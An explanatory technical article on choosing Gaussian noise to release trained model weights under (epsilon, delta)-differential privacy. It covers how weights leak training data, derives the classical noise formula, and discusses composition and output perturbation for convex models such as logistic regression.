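# Gaussian noise calibration for releasing trained model parameters under (epsilon, delta)-differential privacy

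## What differential privacy promises about a trained model

A machine learning model is a function whose behaviour depends on a list of numbers, its parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the function reproduces patterns in a dataset. When the dataset holds medical files or private messages, publishing the parameters can expose facts about the people in it. One remedy is to add random noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to every parameter before release. Calibration means choosing enough noise to hide any one person's data but no more, because noise also makes the model less accurate. The usual standard for "enough" is differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006 for statistics from confidential databases.

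A model's parameters form a vector θ of d numbers. Logistic regression, a simple model for yes/no questions, multiplies each input feature (such as a patient's age or a blood value) by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability. For example, LORIS, a logistic regression model on a US government website, predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy. It has 21 weights and an intercept, so d = 22. Large neural networks have billions of parameters.

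### How weights leak

A model's published parameters can reveal which data it was trained on, even when there are only 22 of them. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) trained many models on every combination of six public patient cohorts, then trained a classifier to identify the cohorts from a model's parameters. Given the published coefficients of LORIS, a clinical prediction model, the classifier gave a score of 1.0000 to the cohort of 964 patients used to develop it and at most 0.0007 to each of the others. A harder test on similar models measured whether the attack could detect the addition of a cohort of 35 patients to the 964. It was right every time when the models averaged their coefficients over repeated training runs, as LORIS does, and about 71% of the time for models from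 a single run. The attack picks cohorts from a known list, so it does not identify individual patients.

A stronger attacker can get down to one person. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, considered someone who knows every training record except one and wants the last. Suppose the developer chose θ to minimise the average loss over n records plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², where λ, the regularisation strength, sets how hard training pulls the weights towards zero. At the minimum the slope of this objective is zero in every direction. For logistic regression that means

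Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ + nλθ = 0,

where xᵢ is the feature vector of person i, yᵢ the true label (0 or 1) and pᵢ the model's predicted probability. The attacker can compute every term except the missing person's, so subtraction yields the vector v = (p − y)x. The first entry of x is always 1, because it belongs to the intercept, and so the first entry of v is p − y. Dividing v by that number gives x exactly, and its sign gives the label. Whether the model overfits makes no difference to the result, though the developer must have trained it all the way to the minimum.

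Neural networks have no such closed formula, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to guess the missing image from a classifier's weights. On handwritten digits, its average error was 0.0089, compared with 0.0232 for the closest image the attacker already held. When the attacker did not know the random starting point of training, the error rose to 0.0695, which is worse than that baseline.

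Language models leak less about a typical record. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test membership inference, the attempt to guess whether a given record was in the training data. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record, where 0.5 is chance. With one pass over a dataset of the usual size, the AUC was above chance but below 0.7 for every model. For one 44-million-parameter model, halving the dataset and passing over it twice raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. These are averages, so a few records could still be much easier to detect.

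A model may leak its training data even if the developer's attacks have found no leak, since those attacks may have been weak. This matters more for released weights than for an online service. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a recipient can copy weights and examine them without limit, and the developer cannot withdraw them, whereas the provider of a query service can shut it down. The paper also describes a test from the European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymisation of July 2026, which compares a release produced with a person's data to one produced without it and checks whether an inference about that person works only on the first. Differential privacy mathematically bounds the difference between these two cases, and the bound holds even for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

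### The definition

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one person's record, which is commonly defined in two ways. Under replacement, D′ is D with one record exchanged for any other, so both have size n. Under add/remove, D′ is D with one record added or removed.

The strength of a guarantee at a given ε depends on whether neighbouring datasets are defined by add/remove or by replacement. Replacing a record is the same as removing one and adding another, so protection under add/remove carries over to replacement with twice the ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a guide for practitioners, therefore rates a replacement guarantee as roughly twice as strong as an add/remove guarantee with the same ε, and warns against comparing ε values directly across the two definitions. However, add/remove also protects the size of the dataset, which replacement treats as public. Kulesza, Suresh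 and Wang (2023), in *Mean estimation in the add-remove model of differential privacy*, give this as a likely reason why practical systems for statistical queries favour add/remove, while academic papers often use replacement because the analysis is simpler.

Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and returns an output, here a parameter vector. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

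Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

One person's record can raise the probability of any outcome to at most e^ε times what it would otherwise be, plus a small δ. The bound holds with the two datasets in either order, so the record cannot make an outcome much less likely either. The probabilities are over the random choices inside M, with the data held fixed.

Randomness is essential because, if training were deterministic, an attacker who knew all but one of the records could retrain the model on each of two candidates for the last one and see which result matched the published weights. The definition covers this attacker because it must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including the two the attacker is trying to tell apart.

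### Reading ε

The factor e^ε is 1.105 at ε = 0.1, about 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10. Suppose an attacker examines the trained parameters and wrongly concludes that a person was in the data 1% of the time when she was not. At ε = 1, the attacker then reaches that conclusion at most 2.72% of the time (plus δ) when she was. More generally, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) states that the false alarm rate times e^ε, plus the rate of missed detections, is at least 1 − δ, and that the same holds with the two rates exchanged. An attacker who starts from even odds can therefore be right at most about 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 73% at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit is 99.995%, which offers almost no protection.

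*How to DP-fy ML* reports that analysts usually choose ε below 1 for simple statistics and accept values up to 10 in deep learning. Large values can still weaken real attacks, because the definition bounds the worst case. When Pareja Monturiol and colleagues retrained their logistic regression with differential privacy, the attack's accuracy at inferring cohort labels from the weights fell from 93% to 64% at ε = 10 and to 52%, close to guessing, at ε = 1. The model's AUC on the main cohort, which measures how well it ranks patients who respond above those who do not, fell from 0.74 to 0.73 at ε = 10 and to 0.58 at ε = 1, by which point the model had lost most of its value.

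A differentially private model can still reveal general facts. If it shows that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, an insurer can draw conclusions about any smoker, including one who never took part in the study. The definition limits only what depends on a person's own record, so the guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If one user supplied 20 training examples and the guarantee covers single examples with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴, the standard conversion weakens the guarantee for that user to ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

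### Reading δ

With δ = 0, an outcome that is impossible without a person's record must also be impossible with it. With δ = 10⁻⁵, that outcome can have a probability of up to 10⁻⁵ when the record is included. A procedure that learns nothing and publishes each record in full, independently with probability δ, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and exposes nδ people on average. At δ = 10⁻⁵, that is 0.01 people for n = 1,000 and ten people for n = 1,000,000. At δ = 1/n, it is one person per release, so δ should be far below 1/n.

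With Gaussian noise, the protection weakens gradually instead of failing in this way, because the same noisy release satisfies the definition for a range of (ε, δ) pairs. For any smaller δ, some larger ε holds.

Researchers track this gradual weakening with the privacy loss of an output, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability densities under D and D′. If the privacy loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, the release is (ε, δ)-differentially private. The converse is false, according to *What is δ, and what δifference does it make?*. Suppose someone answers one yes/no question truthfully with probability 0.75 and lies otherwise. The loss of a truthful answer is ln 3, about 1.1, so it exceeds ε = 1 with probability 0.75. Yet the definition holds at ε = 1 with a δ of only about 0.07, because δ only has to cover the amount by which 0.75 exceeds e^ε times 0.25, the probability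 of the same answer if the truth were the opposite. This is why the blog post *The privacy loss random variable* calls the popular reading of δ as "the probability that something goes wrong" a shortcut that is not always accurate.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

How much noise a release needs depends on how far one record can move it. Let f be the computation before noise, with a vector of d numbers as output. Its sensitivity is

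Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

the largest Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared differences) between the outputs on any two neighbours. The maximum runs over all possible datasets, so Δ does not depend on the one at hand.

The simplest example is the mean of n vectors, each of length at most 1. Suppose n = 1,000 and every vector equals one unit vector u. Replacing one of them with −u moves the mean from u to 0.998u, a distance of 0.002. No replacement can move the mean farther, so Δ = 2/n.

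Under add/remove, people often quote a bound of 1/n for the mean, half the 2/n bound under replacement. The 1/n bound holds if the developer divides the sum by a fixed number n, because removing one vector of length at most 1 then moves the result by at most 1/n. If the divisor is the actual number of records, the change can still be 2/n. For example, if a dataset contains 999 copies of a unit vector u and one copy of −u, removing −u moves the mean from 0.998u to u. The usual solution is to add noise to both the sum and the count, then divide. For single numbers in a known range, Kulesza and colleagues designed such a method whose worst-case error matches the best possible under replacement, up to terms that vanish as the dataset grows. In that setting, protecting the size of a large dataset adds almost no error.

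The noise comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve. With mean 0 and standard deviation σ its density at z is

exp(−z² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)),

and about 68% of draws fall within σ of zero, about 95% within 2σ. The Gaussian mechanism draws d such numbers independently, one for each coordinate, and releases f(D) + Z, where Z is the vector of draws.

The possible outputs for D form a round cloud centred on f(D), and those for D′ form an identical cloud whose centre is at most Δ away. The cloud looks the same from every direction, so only the distance between the centres matters, whatever d is. This is why the Gaussian mechanism uses Euclidean distance to measure sensitivity. Other mechanisms use the sum of the absolute changes, which can be much larger. If one record moves each of 10,000 parameters by 0.01, the sum is 100 and the Euclidean distance is 1. Far out on the side away from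 D′, the ratio of the density for D to the density for D′ grows without limit, so no finite ε covers every output and the Gaussian mechanism always needs a positive δ. Researchers worked out exactly how large σ must be for a given Δ, ε and δ only in 2018, twelve years after the definition appeared.

The loss of accuracy does depend on d, because the noise vector has a typical length of σ√d. For a mean of vectors with d = 100 and σ = 5Δ, n = 10,000 records give σ = 0.001 and noise of length about 0.01, which is small beside a mean of length near 1. With n = 100, the noise is about as long as the mean.

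For a trained model, f is the whole training procedure and f(D) is θ. Computing the mean is the easiest case of training, since the mean minimises the average squared distance to the records. For most other models Δ is harder to determine, and much of the work on noisy weights goes into bounding it. From here on, the symbols have the following meanings.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | number of records in the dataset |
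| d | number of parameters |
| Δ | Euclidean sensitivity before noise |
| σ | standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate |
| ε | privacy budget |
| δ | failure probability |
| λ | regularisation strength |

### Post-processing

Once the noisy vector is out, anyone can compute anything from it without weakening the guarantee, provided the computation does not use the private data again. Let M be (ε, δ)-differentially private and g a fixed function of its output. For any set S of values of g, let T be the set of outputs t with g(t) ∈ S. Then for neighbours D and D′

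Pr[g(M(D)) ∈ S] = Pr[M(D) ∈ T]

≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ

= e^ε · Pr[g(M(D′)) ∈ S] + δ.

A randomized g is equivalent to a fixed function picked at random, and averaging the inequality over the picks gives the same bound. Because g can be an attack, a compression of the model or a prediction for a new patient, every prediction made from the noisy weights satisfies the same (ε, δ) guarantee as the weights.

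Post-processing preserves the privacy guarantee only if it does not use the private data again, and this condition is easy to break. If a developer makes twenty noisy versions of a model and publishes the one that scores best on the training records, the choice uses those records again, so post-processing does not cover it. The twenty versions then count as separate releases from the same data, and under the basic rule for combining releases (composition), their ε values add up, as do their δ values.

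## The first formulas for Gaussian noise, 2003–2014

The first rules for setting the noise were for counts from a confidential database. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database with one secret bit for each of n people, such as whether the person has a certain disease. An analyst names any group of people and receives an approximate count of the ones in it.

If every answer is within E of the true count, an attacker with unlimited computing time can ask about every possible group, then search for a list of n bits that agrees with all the answers to within E. One of these groups consists of the people whom the list marks as 1 but whose true bit is 0. The list's count for this group and the true count, which is zero, are both within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same holds for the people wrongly marked as 0, so the attacker gets at most 4E people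 wrong. With a million people and errors of up to 1,000, that is at most 4,000 mistakes, so at least 99.6% of the bits are correct.

The error has to grow in proportion to n to stop this attacker. Attackers with realistic computing power still succeed unless the error reaches about √n, according to the summary of this work in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006).

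### From limited queries to δ

These attacks need many answers, so much less noise is enough if the database answers far fewer than n queries. In *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases*, Dwork and Nissim (2004) developed this idea for records with several attributes. For each query, their database flips R fair coins and adds the number of heads minus R/2 to the true count. R is proportional to T, the number of queries allowed.

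They defined privacy by how much the answers can change an attacker's belief. If the attacker thinks a person has some trait with probability p, the log-odds of that belief are ln(p/(1 − p)). The answers may shift the log-odds by more than a set amount only with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. A shift of 0.1, for example, raises a belief from 50% to 52.5%.

A year later Blum, Dwork and colleagues (2005), in *Practical Privacy*, replaced the coins with normal noise and gave the probability of failure its own symbol, δ. For T queries, each a sum to which one person contributes between 0 and 1, their noise has variance

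R > 8T ln²(T/δ) / ε².

The shift in log-odds then exceeds ε with probability at most δ. With T = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation of the noise is about 456. For comparison, if half of a population has some trait, the number who have it in a random sample of a million people has a standard deviation of 500. The noise therefore reduces accuracy less than sampling does, as long as the database is large and the queries are few.

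Blum and colleagues also built learning algorithms out of such noisy sums, including a perceptron, an early method for finding a line or plane that separates two classes. In each round, the algorithm sums the records that the current weights misclassify, adds noise and uses the result to correct the weights.

They also noticed that normal noise can leak information when a draw is very large. They proposed instead noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|/b), now called Laplace noise, with b = T/ε, which needs no δ. Its standard deviation is √2·T/ε, so it grows with T, while that of normal noise grows roughly with √T. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, their formula for normal noise gives a smaller error only beyond about 1,400 queries.

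In 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith dropped the attacker's beliefs from the definition of privacy and instead compared output probabilities under neighbouring datasets. Their definition, which they called ε-indistinguishability, is differential privacy with δ = 0. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy it for any σ, because the ratio of the output densities under neighbouring datasets has no upper limit.

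*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added δ to the definition of differential privacy so that it would cover the Gaussian noise used in earlier results. The additive δ relaxes the limit on the ratio of output probabilities for unlikely events. The paper's main subject was how participants can generate noise jointly without a trusted administrator, even if some of them cheat.

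They also warned that the inequality with δ must hold for sets of outputs, not just single outputs. For example, a procedure could publish a person's record together with a random integer between 1 and a million. Each output has a probability of only 10⁻⁶, so the procedure would pass a test of single outputs at δ = 10⁻⁵, even though it always reveals the record. The set of all outputs that contain the record has probability 1, so the procedure fails the definition.

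### Laplace noise and Gaussian noise

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity* also introduced sensitivity as the quantity that determines how much noise to add. Earlier methods treated a result with d numbers as d separate queries. In a histogram that sorts people into d bins, replacing one person's record can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1, however many bins there are. The absolute changes sum to at most 2, so Dwork, McSherry and colleagues could add noise that does not depend on d, while the earlier methods needed noise proportional to √d.

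Δ₁ denotes the largest possible sum of absolute changes. Adding Laplace noise with scale b = Δ₁/ε to each coordinate gives differential privacy with δ = 0. The joint density of the noise at a point z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁/b), where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. Moving the centre by an ℓ₁ distance of at most Δ₁ changes the exponent by at most Δ₁/b = ε, so the ratio of the two densities never exceeds e^ε, even for extreme outputs.

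The scale of Gaussian noise depends on the Euclidean distance Δ that one record can move the output, rather than the L1 distance. The two distances are equal when the record changes a single coordinate, and they differ most, by a factor of √d, when it changes all d coordinates equally. The gap tends to be large for trained models, because one training record usually shifts all the weights a little.

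Laplace noise must grow with d as long as δ = 0. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, considers k numbers, each of which one record can change by 1. With Laplace scale b = k/ε, the density ratio is exactly e^ε at some outputs, so no smaller ε is valid. These outputs occur only when all k noise draws are positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for k = 20. With δ = 0, the noise must be large enough to cover even these rare outputs. A small positive δ allows the analysis to ignore them.

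### The privacy loss is itself normal

To derive the formula for σ, fix two neighbours D and D′ and let v = f(D) − f(D′), a vector of length at most Δ. Let L be the privacy loss of the output f(D) + Z, the log-ratio of its densities under D and D′. A positive L means that the output fits D better than D′. The constants in front of the two densities cancel, which leaves

L = (‖Z + v‖² − ‖Z‖²) / (2σ²) = (2 Z·v + ‖v‖²) / (2σ²).

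Here Z·v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

Rotation doesn't change the distribution of the noise Z, so we can rotate the axes until the first one points along v. The noise still consists of d independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and only the first draw, g, enters the dot product, because v has no component along the other axes. Hence Z·v = ‖v‖·g, which reduces the d-dimensional problem to one about a single normal variable, even when d is in the billions.

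Take the worst case, ‖v‖ = Δ. Then

L = (Δ/σ²)·g + Δ²/(2σ²).

The privacy loss is a normal random variable multiplied by one constant and shifted by another, so it is also normal. Its mean is η = Δ²/(2σ²) and its variance is (Δ/σ²)²·σ² = Δ²/σ² = 2η. The ratio Δ/σ alone therefore determines how much the release reveals. If a record moves the output by less than Δ, both the mean and the variance shrink, and large losses become rarer.

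### Solving for σ

The next step turns this into an (ε, δ) guarantee. Take any set S of outputs and divide it into the part where L ≤ ε and the part where L > ε. In the first part the density under D is at most e^ε times the density under D′. The second part has probability at most Pr[L > ε] under D. Therefore

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + Pr[L > ε],

and it is enough to choose σ so that Pr[L > ε] ≤ δ. Subtracting the mean of L and dividing by its standard deviation turns the condition L > ε into N > t, where N is a normal number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and

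t = (ε − η)/√(2η) = εσ/Δ − Δ/(2σ).

The probability that N exceeds t has no closed formula, but a simple upper bound exists. It is the area under exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) to the right of t. In that region x/t is more than 1, so multiplying by x/t only increases the area, and the new integral has an exact value:

Pr[N > t] ≤ exp(−t²/2) / (t√(2π)).

Now write σ = cΔ/ε and look for the constant c. Substitution gives t = c − ε/(2c), and so t² is at least c² − ε. The bound becomes

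Pr[L > ε] ≤ e^(ε/2) · exp(−c²/2) / (t√(2π)).

This is where the proof needs ε to be at most 1. In that range e^(ε/2) is at most 1.65, and t is at least 7/6 provided c is at least 1.5. Putting in these numbers gives

Pr[L > ε] ≤ 0.57 · exp(−c²/2).

The choice c = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) makes exp(−c²/2) equal to 0.8δ, and the right-hand side is then about 0.46δ. (It also makes c at least 1.5 whenever δ is below 0.4.) The result is the classical formula:

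σ = Δ·√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth published this version, with the constant 1.25, in 2014. They required the privacy loss to stay between −ε and ε, so the probability of crossing each limit could be at most δ/2, and the bound of 0.46δ meets that requirement. The definition of differential privacy requires only the upper limit, because it also applies with D and D′ exchanged. A somewhat smaller constant would therefore also have worked.

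The 2006 version has a 2 in place of 1.25. *Our Data, Ourselves* treats a single sum that one record can change by at most 1. It finds the noise value at which the density ratio reaches e^ε, x = εσ² − 1/2, and bounds the probability that the noise exceeds it. This gives a variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε², again for ε of at most 1. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives both formulas for general Δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the 2014 version's standard deviation is about 2% smaller.

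The proof fails when ε is above 1 because the factor e^(ε/2) keeps growing while the constant in the formula stays fixed. For large enough ε, the formula gives too little noise. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, therefore state the classical theorem only for ε between 0 and 1.

### The formula in numbers

For Δ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives σ = √(2 ln 125,000) ≈ 4.845. The privacy loss then has mean 0.021 and standard deviation 0.206, so most outputs are almost equally likely under either dataset. A loss of 1 lies 4.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the probability of exceeding it is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. This is roughly a ninth of the allowed δ, so the formula meets the privacy guarantee here but adds more noise than necessary.

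The three inputs have very different effects on σ:

| Δ | ε | δ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 4.845 |
| 10 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 48.45 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.4845 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 48.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 4.344 |
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.299 |

A tenfold rise in sensitivity or a tenfold cut in ε multiplies the noise by ten. Cutting δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ adds only 9%, because δ sits inside a logarithm and a square root, and cutting it to 10⁻¹⁰ adds just 41%. Since raising δ reduces the noise so little, a developer who wants much less noise has to accept a larger ε or lower the sensitivity.

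For a mean, more data lowers σ by reducing the sensitivity. The earlier mean of 1,000 vectors has a sensitivity of 0.002, so σ is 0.0097 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 vectors, the sensitivity is 0.0002, and σ falls to 0.0011 even if the developer also lowers δ to 10⁻⁶ to suit the larger dataset.

The formula also shows when Gaussian noise can be smaller than Laplace noise. Suppose one record moves all d coordinates equally, by a total Euclidean distance of Δ. Laplace noise then needs a standard deviation of √2·√d·Δ/ε on each coordinate, and Gaussian noise needs √(2 ln(1.25/δ))·Δ/ε. The Gaussian standard deviation is smaller when d exceeds ln(1.25/δ), whatever ε is. At δ = 10⁻⁵ this threshold is 11.7, so Gaussian noise is smaller for models with 12 or more parameters. It is 27% smaller for a model with 22 parameters, the size of LORIS, and about 29 times smaller for one with 10,000.

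For the histogram, however, Laplace noise is smaller. Changing one record alters only two bins, by 1 each, so the Euclidean distance is √2 and the sum of absolute changes is 2. At ε = 1, the standard deviation is 2.8 for Laplace noise and 6.9 for Gaussian noise. Laplace noise also gives δ = 0.

The definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy fixes both datasets before the mechanism draws the noise. For 10,000 parameters and σ = 4.845Δ, the noise vector is about 485Δ long. If a neighbouring dataset's output before noise differed by Δ in exactly the opposite direction, the privacy loss would be about 20. Such a neighbour may exist for almost every draw. The guarantee still holds, because nobody can know the noise's direction in advance, and a neighbour chosen beforehand almost never lies opposite to it. With δ = 0, the limit on the loss holds for all neighbours at once, even after the release.

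### Several releases from the same data

Training often uses the data more than once, and a developer may release several versions of a model. *Our Data, Ourselves* proves the basic composition rule, which adds the ε and δ values of separate releases. The derivation above gives a much better rule for Gaussian noise.

Let a developer make k releases, each with sensitivity Δ and independent noise of standard deviation σ. Place the k output vectors end to end to form one long vector. Its noise is again independent and normal on every coordinate. One record moves each of the k pieces by at most Δ, so by Pythagoras it moves the long vector by at most

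√(Δ² + Δ² + … + Δ²) = √k·Δ.

The k releases therefore reveal as much as one release with sensitivity √k·Δ. Adding the privacy losses leads to the same result, because the sum of k independent normal losses, each with mean η and variance 2η, is normal with mean kη and variance 2kη.

To keep the overall ε and δ fixed over k releases, the developer multiplies σ by √k. For 100 releases with Δ = 1 and an overall target of ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the basic rule requires each release to satisfy ε = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁷, for which the classical formula gives σ = 572. Treating the 100 releases as one release with sensitivity 10 gives σ = 48.45. Laplace noise for the same 100 numbers would need a standard deviation of 141. The 2005 formula gives 456 for the same number of queries, but under a slightly different definition of privacy.

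The simplest case is a developer who publishes twenty copies of the same weights, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Anyone can average the copies, which reduces the standard deviation to σ/√20, or about σ/4.5. The average reveals as much as a single copy with that much noise, and the rule assigns the twenty copies exactly the same privacy loss as that single copy.

Placing the vectors end to end requires the developer to fix all k computations in advance. The same bound holds if each computation depends on earlier noisy outputs, as in step-by-step training. Given the earlier outputs, the next loss is again normal, with a mean of at most η.

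The releases need not be alike. Zhao and colleagues give the general rule for sensitivities Δ₁, …, Δₖ and noise levels σ₁, …, σₖ, where Δ₁ now means the Euclidean sensitivity of the first release. Together they match a single release whose ratio of sensitivity to noise is

√(Δ₁²/σ₁² + … + Δₖ²/σₖ²).

Two releases with ratios of 0.1 and 0.2 have a combined ratio of √0.05, or about 0.22. Including the noisier release, with a ratio of 0.1, raises the total only 12% above 0.2.

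## Noise added to the weights of convex models, 2008–2020

Every formula for σ starts from the sensitivity Δ, which for a trained model depends on how much changing one record can affect the result of the whole training procedure. In 2008 Kamalika Chaudhuri and Claire Monteleoni worked out Δ for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. Their method, output perturbation, trains the model as usual and adds noise once to the finished weights. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009; published in the Journal of Machine Learning Research in 2011) extended the method to a wider family of models.

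Convex models are models with a convex loss. A convex function, such as a bowl or a flat plane, never curves downward, so it has no separate valleys. Adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² makes the training objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least λ in every direction and has exactly one minimiser.

### How far one record moves the minimiser

Training minimises

J(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

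where ℓᵢ is the loss on record i. Suppose every ℓᵢ is convex and differentiable, and its gradient never has a length greater than K. For logistic regression the gradient is a number between −1 and 1 times the input xᵢ, so K = 1 if every input has length at most 1.

Let D′ be the dataset D with record n replaced by another, let J′ be its objective, and let θ and θ′ be the minimisers of J and J′. The gradient of J′ at θ′ is zero, and J and J′ differ in only one term of the average. Therefore

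∇J(θ′) = ∇J(θ′) − ∇J′(θ′) = (1/n)(∇ℓₙ(θ′) − ∇ℓ′ₙ(θ′)).

Both gradients on the right have length at most K, so ∇J(θ′) has length at most 2K/n. Strong convexity gives a limit from the other side. Because J curves upward by at least λ and its gradient at θ is zero,

∇J(θ′)·(θ′ − θ) ≥ λ‖θ′ − θ‖².

A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so the left side is at most (2K/n)·‖θ′ − θ‖. Dividing both sides by λ‖θ′ − θ‖ gives

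‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ 2K/(nλ).

The same argument gives the familiar sensitivity of 2/n for the mean, where the loss is half the squared distance from θ to the record and has curvature 1 without a penalty.

### A running example

Suppose a developer trains a yes/no classifier on 50,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels, each scaled to length at most 1. The model has d = 784 weights and no intercept, and λ = 0.01. With K = 1, the sensitivity is Δ = 2/(50,000 × 0.01) = 0.004.

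Chaudhuri and colleagues wanted δ = 0, so they drew a noise vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/Δ), where Δ is the sensitivity of the weights. This noise protects the data for the same reason Laplace noise does. To sample b, the developer picks a random direction and then draws a length from a gamma distribution with mean dΔ/ε, where d is the number of weights. With d = 784, Δ = 0.004 and ε = 1, the expected length is about 3.1.

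Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁵ is much shorter than the original noise. The classical formula gives σ = 4.845 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0194, so the noise vector has a typical length of 0.0194 × √784 ≈ 0.54. Exact calibration lowers σ to about 0.0149. The length grows with √d for Gaussian noise and with d for the original noise.

With all weights at zero, the logistic loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 on every record. The minimiser's regularised loss is no higher, so (λ/2)‖θ‖² is at most 0.693, and at λ = 0.01 θ has length at most 11.8. Lowering λ to 0.001 would make this limit about three times as large, but it would make the noise ten times as long. A smaller λ therefore reduces the distortion from the penalty but increases the distortion from the noise.

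The noise shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so more data reduces it. Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2023) used this in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* to compare how private and ordinary models treat different groups of people. For strongly convex objectives, they proved that the gap between the two models on several standard fairness measures shrinks at a rate of about √d/n.

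With more than two classes, the model has a set of weights for each class. *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction* (van der Maaten and Hannun, 2020) used K = √2 for the multi-class logistic loss. For ten classes, that gives a Δ of 0.0057 for all 7,840 weights together. Ten separate binary models would have a higher combined sensitivity, √10 × 0.004 ≈ 0.0126, because one record can move the weights of each model by up to 0.004.

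### What the bound depends on

A convex loss cannot cancel the curvature of the penalty. The loss of a neural network curves downward in places, so its objective can have two local minima of almost equal value. Replacing one record can then move the global minimum from one to the other, however large n is.

The limit K bounds the influence of a single record on the weights. In linear regression with squared error, this influence grows with the error, so a record with a large enough label can move the weights arbitrarily far. Inputs with a large norm have the same effect in logistic regression.

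Developers usually scale records to meet the limit on their length. Dividing a record by its own length is safe because no other record is involved. Dividing all records by the largest length in the dataset is unsafe because replacing the longest record would rescale all the others. In their experiments, Chaudhuri and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value and then scaled each record. If the largest values came from the private data, the privacy proof does not cover the first step.

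The constant input of 1 that feeds an intercept counts towards the length of the record, and the penalty must include the intercept, which many software packages leave out. If the penalty omits the intercept and every label in the dataset is positive, the loss keeps falling as the intercept grows, so no minimiser exists. Changing a single label creates a minimiser, so the sensitivity is infinite.

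Without any penalty, changing one record can change all the weights by a large amount. If a plane separates the two classes perfectly, longer weights always give a lower loss, but this stops being true once one record lands on the wrong side. The lasso, which penalises the sum of absolute weights to set many of them to zero, does not solve the problem because it adds no curvature. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that, with this penalty, changing one record can significantly change the solution for some datasets.

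The proof also requires the loss to have a gradient everywhere, which excludes the hinge loss of support vector machines (SVMs), another common type of classifier, because it has a kink. Chaudhuri and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. Without noise, releasing parameters trained with a kinked loss can be especially revealing. In *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, which has the same main title as the Chaudhuri paper, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014) give the example of the median of a set of points, the place with the smallest total distance to them. The median is typically one of the points, so publishing it reveals a record.

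Kernel methods, which draw curved boundaries between classes, make predictions from weighted sums over the training points, so anyone who uses the model needs a copy of those points. Chaudhuri and colleagues avoided this by passing every input through a random transformation chosen without looking at the data. They then trained an ordinary linear model on the results, and the bound applies to that model.

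The factor 1/n appears because each record affects only one term of the average. *Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (Hamm, Cao and Belkin, 2016) describes a case where one change can affect every term. Many parties each train a classifier, and the classifiers vote on labels for a set of public examples, which are then used to train a final model. If the votes are tied on every example, changing one party's classifier can flip every label, so the bound is 2/λ regardless of the number of examples. Weighting each label by its share of the votes reduces the bound to 2/(Mλ) for M parties.

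#### Stopping early

The bound compares exact minimisers, but real training stops when the gradient is small enough. If the developer stops at a point where the gradient of J has length τ, strong convexity puts that point within τ/λ of the minimiser. This can happen on both datasets and in opposite directions, so the sensitivity becomes

Δ = 2K/(nλ) + 2τ/λ.

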